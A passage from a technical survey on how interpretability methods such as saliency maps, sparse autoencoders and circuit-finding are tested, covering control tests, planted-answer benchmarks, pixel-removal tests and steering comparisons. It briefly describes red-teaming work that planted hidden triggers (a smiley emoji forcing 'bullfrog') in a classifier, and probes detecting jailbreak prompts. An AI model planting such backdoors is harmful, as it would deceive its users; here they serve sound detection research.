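| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones, but the match depends on choosing the best restricted SAE for each score. The frozen decoder comes close on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, but no restricted SAE matches the trained one on every score. Across two models and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

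The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds, because it can still learn a great deal about real features. Suppose a starting direction *u* is perpendicular to a real feature *f*, and both have length 1. Training can move the SAE's direction to 0.8*u* + 0.6*f*, which stays within the 0.8 limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the real feature. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

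The same problem affects the comparison of labels. Labels predicted the activations of the soft-frozen SAE's features with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. Only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 with the frozen encoder, whose detectors really are random.

The more convincing result is the frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64, which it reaches with random detectors. The frozen decoder's score of 0.69 is unsurprising, because that SAE still has a learned encoder and probing uses only the feature strengths that the encoder produces. The frozen encoder can score well because, among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will correlate with almost any concept, and the test picks the best one. A high probing score may therefore partly reflect the size of the SAE.

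The editing test is weak for a different reason: at the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, its scores varied too little to show much about which features are real. Every SAE there scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether trained or restricted. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a rejection of SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three restricted versions alongside it.

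### Training the same autoencoder twice

If features belong to the model, two SAEs that differ only in their seed, the number that sets the random starting weights, should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report the opposite in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds among the known failures of SAEs.

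SAEs from repeated training can disagree even when their reconstruction errors are nearly equal. Li trained SAEs on two layers of Pythia-70M in eight runs, the first six with different seeds. The share of variance they left unexplained at the first layer ranged only from 10.90 to 10.94 percent. But an attribution graph built from one run's features lost much of its content when Li translated it into another run's features. Most of the lost content was on features just below the second SAE's activation cutoff. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which features activate, even where both SAEs contain similar directions.

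Slow movement of the decoder directions during training may also contribute to the differences between runs. Korznikov and colleagues followed an SAE whose explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of its training, close to its final 0.86. By then, most of its decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. If an SAE can reconstruct activations well with directions close to its starting ones, training puts little pressure on different runs to reach the same features. Later training could still bring the runs closer together, so slow early movement doesn't explain the final differences by itself.

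### Changing the size

Researchers also choose how many features an SAE has, and changing that number doesn't change the language model. Because of feature splitting, larger SAEs don't simply add new features to those of smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues argue against treating any SAE's features as the model's basic units.

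Features also activate less reliably on similar texts as SAEs grow. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activate a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity, the proportion of the new texts that also activated it. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs across seven SAE designs. It also fell as SAEs for Gemma 2 2B grew from about 65,000 features to a million.

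A feature with a high label score can still have low sensitivity. In one SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these were active on half or fewer of the new texts written to imitate their real examples. Bad imitations don't seem to be the cause, because human raters called 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

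The comparison between sizes is less certain, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were too rare or that stopped activating on shortened text. This removed 51 percent of features for the smallest Gemma SAEs and 79 percent for the largest. The remaining features may be simpler than average, so the measured sensitivity could be too high, especially for the largest SAEs.

### Faults in the method and faults in the score

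The tests of saliency maps and SAEs compare different things, although they look similar. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations. When guided backpropagation gives the same map for a trained and a random network, a better score can't reveal a difference, so the method itself is at fault, at least for that task. Integrated gradients fails only when the maps leave out the signs of the attributions, so the problem is how people display and compare the maps.

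Heap and colleagues mostly compared scores, which were similar for the SAE features of trained and random networks. The features themselves differed, as their entropy showed. These SAEs would therefore pass the test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to maps, which requires the output to change when the network loses what it has learned. The mistake is using label scores as evidence of learning. The probing result for random encoders has a similar cause, since having many features to choose from raises the score.

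When SAE features differ between seeds and sizes, the fault is in the SAE method, because the language model stays the same. Gradient-based attribution largely avoids this problem. With a fixed network, input and reference input, integrated gradients gives the same attributions every time, and SmoothGrad averages out most of the randomness it adds. But repeatability doesn't make an attribution faithful, since an edge detector also gives the same output every time.

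## Tests where the right answer is known

A control test can expose an explanation that doesn't depend on what the network learned, but it can't confirm that an explanation is correct. To confirm a saliency map, a researcher would have to know which pixels the network used, and nobody knows this for ordinary photographs. Deleting the highlighted pixels doesn't confirm the map either, because the network's output may change just because the image now has holes in it.

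Retraining removes that objection but raises another. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and others on only the pixels with the smallest. On two sets of photographs, the small-gradient pixels gave more accurate networks when less than about 40 percent of the pixels were kept. This result counts against the gradients only if the new networks rely on the same features as the original one.

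Researchers can avoid both problems by building the data, or the network itself, so that they know in advance what the output depends on. These tests are less realistic because the features researchers plant tend to be simpler and stronger than the ones networks learn from natural data.

### A digit and an empty block

Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset for this purpose. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it gives no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. A good saliency map should therefore highlight the digit and not the pattern.

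The gradients highlighted both blocks after ordinary training but only the digit after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients were marking places where a digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit.

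A model with two inputs shows how leakage arises. Suppose a signal of +1 or −1 appears in one of two positions, with 0 in the other. The sign of the score *x*₁ + *x*₂ classifies every case correctly. At (1, 0) the score's gradient is (1, 1), so the empty position looks as important as the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer can behave the same way. One of the classifiers that separate the two classes by the largest margin has a gradient that is equally large wherever the signal could appear and zero where it never does.

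Gradient times input gives (1, 0) in this example, but only because the empty position contains a zero. In BlockMNIST, the empty block contains lines, and integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and occlusion all highlighted that block in ordinary networks.

Whether leakage is an error depends on the question being asked. The derivative at the empty position is correct, because putting a signal there would change the score. Shah and colleagues grant this, but object that people read a highlighted region as a reason for the prediction. If occluding the pattern changes the score, the network isn't ignoring the pattern completely, even when the label stays the same. The planted answer may therefore be a little less certain than it was designed to be.

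Adversarial training isn't a general remedy either. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and clear gradients from the adversarially trained network don't explain the original one.

### Grids of photographs

Another way to create a test with a known answer is to put several photographs into one image. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged photographs of different classes in two-by-two grids and measured what fraction of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25.

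The gradient methods did little better than that at the level of pixels. Grad-CAM did much better, but it explains only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at the same late layer, both did almost as well as Grad-CAM.

In an ordinary grid, though, the right answer isn't quite known. If two of the photographs show dogs of different breeds, the fur in one may raise the score for the other's breed. So Rao and colleagues built a stricter version in which the network processes each photograph separately and each score depends on only one of them. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

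Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the image that could not affect the score. Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 on each of two dogs, but only the first dog can affect the score. The gradient is 0.4 in the first dog's quarter of the grid and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid to get 0.1, then multiplies the activation at every position by that average, so both dogs get 0.5.

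The gradient methods scored almost perfectly on the strict grid, but this was almost guaranteed, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. The grid shows where attribution can't belong, but not which pixels matter within the right photograph.

Blurring helped on the ordinary grids. On one network, VGG11, heavily blurred integrated gradients at the pixel level located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Individual pixel scores may therefore be noisy even when their totals over a region are informative. Blurring also worked for gradient times input on VGG11, but not on a version with batch normalisation, which shifts activations so that their signs are no longer meaningful. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also reports results on three-by-three grids, where every method generally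 located the right photograph less well.

### Hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created a test with a known answer by further training a photograph classifier on a dataset in which a few images had a trigger and a wrong label. Afterwards, pasting a smiley emoji onto almost any photograph made the network classify it as a bullfrog, and a green star on a wallet made it answer "orangutan". The network's accuracy on images without a trigger fell by 2.9 percentage points.

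They planted twelve triggers, including pasted patches, textures and natural objects, but tested attribution only on the patches. For 100 images with a patch, they measured how well the maps from each of 16 attribution methods correlated with the patch's position. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. Plain saliency maps did modestly better on average, but integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation did not.

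This is a poor result for a favourable case, since the engineer already has images that contain the trigger. However, the measure may be somewhat unfair to methods that score single pixels. If the network recognises the emoji by its eyes and mouth, a faithful map will highlight those and not the whole patch. Occlusion, by contrast, produces solid blocks. Casper and colleagues doubt that failing their test proves a tool worthless. They also tested feature visualization and related methods by asking people to recognise the triggers in the generated images.

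### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against known features without a language model. They choose a set of directions, add up a few at a time to make artificial activations, train an SAE on these, and count how many of the directions it finds.

The number of features recovered depends heavily on how many are active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a modified training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions when each activation contained only three. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs generally miss some features unless the features are extremely sparse. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three SAE designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features,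 although a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the settings. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering the features that produced them.

Real features also depend on one another. For example, something can't be a golden retriever without being a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes such relationships in artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Most of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model.

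One score is the average cosine similarity between SAE directions and true directions, with each SAE direction matched to a different true one. Another, F1, measures whether an SAE feature is active on the right inputs. Suppose a true feature is active on 100 inputs and the matching SAE feature is active on 60, 54 of them among those 100. The SAE feature's precision is 54/60 = 0.9 and its recall is 54/100 = 0.54. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.9 × 0.54 / (0.9 + 0.54), or about 0.68.

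No design recovered all the true features. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores but were poor at reconstruction. Their training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on, which encourages the SAEs to keep general concepts whole. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, were better at reconstruction but scored poorly. They exploited accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations, without learning the true features.

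Researchers can also use planted features to evaluate benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to check whether standard SAE scores, such as probing with a few features, rise and fall with how well the SAE recovers the true features.

### Finding circuits in shared models

Artificial activations leave out the rest of the model, so tests on them can't show whether a method finds the parts that produce an answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers both families of methods on the same four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding a particular variable inside an activation. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an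 apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

In the circuit track, a method scores every connection between the model's parts. The evaluation keeps the highest-scoring connections and patches the rest with values from a different prompt, such as one with the names exchanged. If the kept connections are the ones that matter, the model should still prefer the right answer. Faithfulness measures this as

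*f* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_empty) / (*m*_model − *m*_empty)

where *m* is the preference for the right answer over the other prompt's answer, and "empty" means that everything is patched. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −4 when everything is patched and 2 for the circuit, then *f* = 6/8 = 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues compute *f* for circuits of many sizes and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. CPR keeps rising when circuits do the task better than the model. On the sentences with names, one method reached a CPR of 3.20 in Gemma 2, which is possible only if some circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than the model does. CMD gets worse in such cases, so it is the better measure of whether a circuit explains the model.

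Mueller and colleagues also trained a separate model to solve the name task with a circuit they had specified, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. Unlike the other two scores, the score for this model uses a known correct answer. It is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2, CMD | Names, Qwen 2.5, CMD | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1, CMD |
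|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not tested |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
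| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the real models, on both CPR and CMD. It needs only five steps between the two prompts, while the version over activations takes longer because it repeats the steps for each layer.

The methods rank differently on the planted circuit, where the overall winner scores 0.71, slightly below plain attribution patching. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in this column mean little, but the 0.28 for exact patching is hard to dismiss as noise. Exact patching measures the effects that attribution patching estimates, yet it tended to rank the planted connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because the effect of patching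 one connection may not predict the effect of patching many together.

A low CMD is also partly due to similarity between the method and the test. Methods that found circuits using values from the other prompt beat versions that used average values, as expected when the evaluation also uses the other prompt.

### Finding a known variable

The second track starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, for example that it carries the one when adding. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If a researcher has found the features that hold the carry, copying their values from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

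The methods differ in the features they can swap. Distributed alignment search learns supervised directions by training on the hypothesis itself. For the other methods, a learned mask selects which neurons, SAE features or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) to swap. The SAEs are publicly available. The table gives percentages averaged over layers.

| Features swapped | Position of the right choice, Gemma 2 | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 | Carry, Gemma 2 |
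|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 77 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| Neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 | 33 |
| Principal components | 52 | 63 | 37 | 32 |
| SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 | 32 |
| The whole activation | 44 | 48 | 35 | 29 |

SAE features did no better than plain neurons, and on the position of the right choice they did clearly worse. Even at their best layer they reached only 65 percent on that variable, compared with 77 percent for swapping the whole activation. (Here "neuron" means any single number in an activation, including those in the residual stream.)

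Supervised directions had an advantage over SAE features because their training maximises the score. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fair, since the mask helped both equally, and it counts against SAEs as a way to isolate a variable that a researcher can already name. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because the track includes only variables that researchers had already thought of.

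Every method scored at chance on addition in Gemma 2. The methods may all have missed the carry, or the model may add without using one. Mueller and colleagues allow for both possibilities, and for a third, that the model represents the carry but not along directions. Except for the planted circuit, the benchmark's right answers are hypotheses about natural models, so a low score could mean either that the method is bad or that the hypothesis is false.

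The two tracks also don't rank gradients against learned features. The first asks which connections matter, and the second asks what an activation represents.

### Later entries

In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, one team averaged the scores of three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised CPR on the name task in GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and made other changes to how it selected connections. Together, these changes slightly lowered CMD on several tasks but raised it from 0.14 to 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1. The published results include no scores for any of these entries on the planted circuit, so the methods may have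 become better at predicting the evaluation without becoming better at finding the correct circuit.

The other track had a similar problem. Passing the supervised directions through a non-linear function raised the score for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 percent, but didn't raise the score for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, and large probes have the same weakness.

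After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench to this second step, with a benchmark for AI agents that explain a circuit's components and how they connect.

### From planted answers to large models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their artificial data a lower-bound test. Its activations are built as sums of a few directions, and an SAE design that fails on them is unlikely to work in a language model, where activations may not have that structure. Success shows only that the design works on activations that do. Failure must also be interpreted carefully, because artificial data can be harder than real data in some respects. Korznikov and colleagues' activations had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in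 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's.

The evidence is mixed on whether these rankings carry over to real models. On both artificial data and real language models, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on the tests, so artificial data seems to predict which SAE designs are better. Results on the planted circuit were much less predictive. Information flow routes tied with the overall winner on it, at 0.71, but scored close to random on several tasks in real models.

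Success on planted answers is a reason to try a method on a large model before one that failed, but not to believe a particular explanation the method gives. Planted triggers in otherwise ordinary networks come closest to the real task, but Casper and colleagues point out that such training creates unusually strong associations, so a method that finds them may still miss the weaker ones a network learns by itself.

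## Interventions and comparisons with simpler methods

Most networks contain no planted trigger or circuit, so nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Researchers can still test an explanation by intervening. If a heatmap marks certain pixels as important, removing them should lower the class score. If a learned feature represents a bridge, strengthening it should make the model write about bridges.

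### Deleting the highest-scored pixels

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, test heatmaps by destroying the parts of the image that they rank highest:

1. Divide the image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by attribution.
2. Replace the top region with random colours and record the class score.
3. Do the same with the next region, and continue for 100 regions, or 15.7 percent of the image.
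4. Average the drop from the original score over all steps, counting the untouched image as a drop of 0.

Suppose the score starts at 10. Following one heatmap's order lowers it to 4, 3 and 2, and following another's lowers it to 9, 7 and 2. The average drops are (0 + 6 + 7 + 8)/4 = 5.25 and (0 + 1 + 3 + 8)/4 = 3. Both orders end at 2, but the first has a larger average drop because its heatmap ranked the important region first.

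Relevance propagation did best on three sets of photographs, and the plain gradient did worst. On one set, which came from a different source than the classifier's training images, the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues include inventors of relevance propagation, but their explanation for the result doesn't depend on who ran the test. A gradient describes one particular small change to the image, while the test makes large, arbitrary ones.

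The main objection to removing parts of the image is that the score may fall just because the classifier never saw such damaged photographs during training. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) makes the damage less obvious by filling the holes with colours inferred from their surroundings. In its comparison, integrated gradients lowered the score fastest at first but then stalled, so the ranking of methods can also depend on how much of the image is removed.

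### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much a classifier's accuracy falls because altered images differ from those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed for classification, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

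The ROAR (remove and retrain) test removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains five new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A large fall in accuracy means the removed pixels held information that the others couldn't replace. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after removing 90 percent of the pixels, so lower is better.

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
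|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The three standard methods and ordinary SmoothGrad all did worse than random guessing. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but combine their gradients differently. Suppose one pixel's gradient is 3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half, and another's is always 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients, giving 0 and 1. SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, giving 9 and 1, and VarGrad takes their variance, giving 9 and 0, so only SmoothGrad ranks the second pixel higher. Squaring a single gradient without averaging helped only slightly, and Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why squaring and averaging together worked so well.

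A drawback of retraining is that the test no longer measures the network that the heatmap explains. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, the original network may rely on one and the retrained network on the other. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained networks kept their original accuracy on small photographs until 70 percent of the pixels, chosen by integrated gradients, had been removed. Either integrated gradients chose the wrong pixels, or the remaining pixels were good enough substitutes.

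### What the shape of a hole gives away

A retrained network can also learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the object's side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classifiers that saw only the shape of the removed area reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for classifiers that saw the full images.

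Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of methods, so ROAD skips it and takes less than 1 percent of the time ROAR needs. The filling also reversed one of ROAR's results. Of four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the one smoothed with SmoothGrad ranked last when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, but first when they were filled using neighbouring pixels. It then beat the squared and variance versions that Hooker and colleagues had favoured.

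Neither test corrects for a bias toward blurred heatmaps. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network, yet Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Blurring might legitimately help by averaging out noise, as it did on the grids of photographs. But Song and colleagues also compared two ways of removing 90 percent of a bird photograph at random, without using a network. Removing scattered pixels left retrained networks with 62.0 percent accuracy, while removing one rectangle left them with 5.3 percent. The tests therefore favor large holes for their shape alone, which may account for part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since both tended to remove whole objects.

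*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD to keep the shape of the removed regions from leaking information, and also checks how well its heatmaps overlap with objects. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how smooth the heatmaps are alongside any score of this kind.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known intervention on a learned feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the 34 million features in the largest SAE was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

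The researchers clamped this feature, which means that they held its strength at a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure. The SAE splits an activation *x* into its reconstruction and an error. The researcher changes the feature's strength from *z* to a chosen value α, rebuilds the activation and adds the old error back. Everything except the clamped feature cancels, leaving

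*x*′ = *x* + (α − *z*)*d*

where *d* is the feature's direction in the decoder. Clamping thus adds a multiple of one direction to the activation and leaves the rest alone.

Templeton and colleagues set α to ten times the feature's highest observed strength. If that maximum were 5, clamping would add 50*d* at every token where the feature was inactive. When asked about its physical form, the unmodified model answered that it was an AI and had none, but with the feature clamped, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public use a version of the clamped model for a day in May 2024, and when users asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

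The experiment shows that the direction affects the output in the way its label suggests, which a list of activating texts can't do. It is weaker evidence about the feature's normal role. Setting the activation to ten times its maximum gives the later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, much as masking parts of a photograph does to a classifier. A feature that strongly affects the output at that strength might do little at ordinary strengths. The experiment also doesn't show whether the feature activates on every mention of the bridge, or whether the model has other ways of representing it. And a user could get much the same behaviour by telling the model to pretend to be a bridge, so the experiment is not evidence that SAEs control models better than simpler methods do.

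### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples that contained it and 72 that did not.

In the detection task, each method scores new texts for the presence of a concept. Some texts without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

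In the steering task, each method has to make the model include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a model that wrote only about the concept and ignored the instruction would do badly.

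| Method | Labelled examples? | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
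| SAE feature chosen with examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.426 | not tested |
| Gradient times input | Yes | 0.246 | not tested |

Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE features on both tasks.

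Much of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to pick the best feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs usually contained a useful feature, but the published labels didn't identify it. Even so, 0.917 is hardly better than the 0.914 from counting words, which requires no access to the model's activations.

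Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering. The linear probe, an extreme case, was among the best detectors and one of the worst at steering. Later layers don't necessarily respond to a direction that separates two sets of activations, as with the direction (4, −3) in the two-neuron network.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input scored below chance at detecting concepts, but they are poorly suited to this task. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on a hidden layer and used each token's contribution to the classifier's output as a detection score. These contributions show which tokens influenced the classifier's prediction, whereas detecting the concept requires only the prediction itself.

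### A partial reversal in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs by relying on poor labels. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. For each set of results they kept only the 50 best matches. They also filtered features by their estimated effect on the output, using a measure that Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov proposed in 2025, but this filter made only a modest difference.

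On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model, SAE features less than 0.2 and prompting about 1.07. This is a large improvement over the SAE features in AxBench, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since these models were trained to follow instructions.

The improvement holds only for selected features. AxBench sampled its concepts at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features that matched a tag most closely. The tags were also simpler than the AxBench labels, and prompting did better with them too. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old labels, the scores stayed close to the original ones. Some SAE features are thus good for steering, but finding them took labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

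### Probes built on SAE features

Detection may be a fairer test of SAEs when labels are scarce or unreliable. An ordinary probe has to learn a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a few examples may not be enough. If SAE features match real concepts, a probe that only has to choose among them should need less data.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe) and four other standard classifiers. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, to see whether adding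 SAE probes to the available methods raised the test score.

With plenty of balanced data, adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding them also gave no average gain with as few as two training examples, with rare classes or with wrong labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

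For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after translation into French because it never activated on the French phrase. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would hide this gap. Tian and colleagues measured low sensitivity in features, meaning that features miss texts similar to those that activate them. This would cause similar failures within a single language.

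An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced an apparent advantage of this kind when their SAE probes used all the tokens and the baseline probes used only the last. Under those conditions, the SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 19.6 percent of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines also used all the tokens.

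### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Their task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds missing from the training data, such as jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safeguards.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit it and did well on similar test prompts, but they were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

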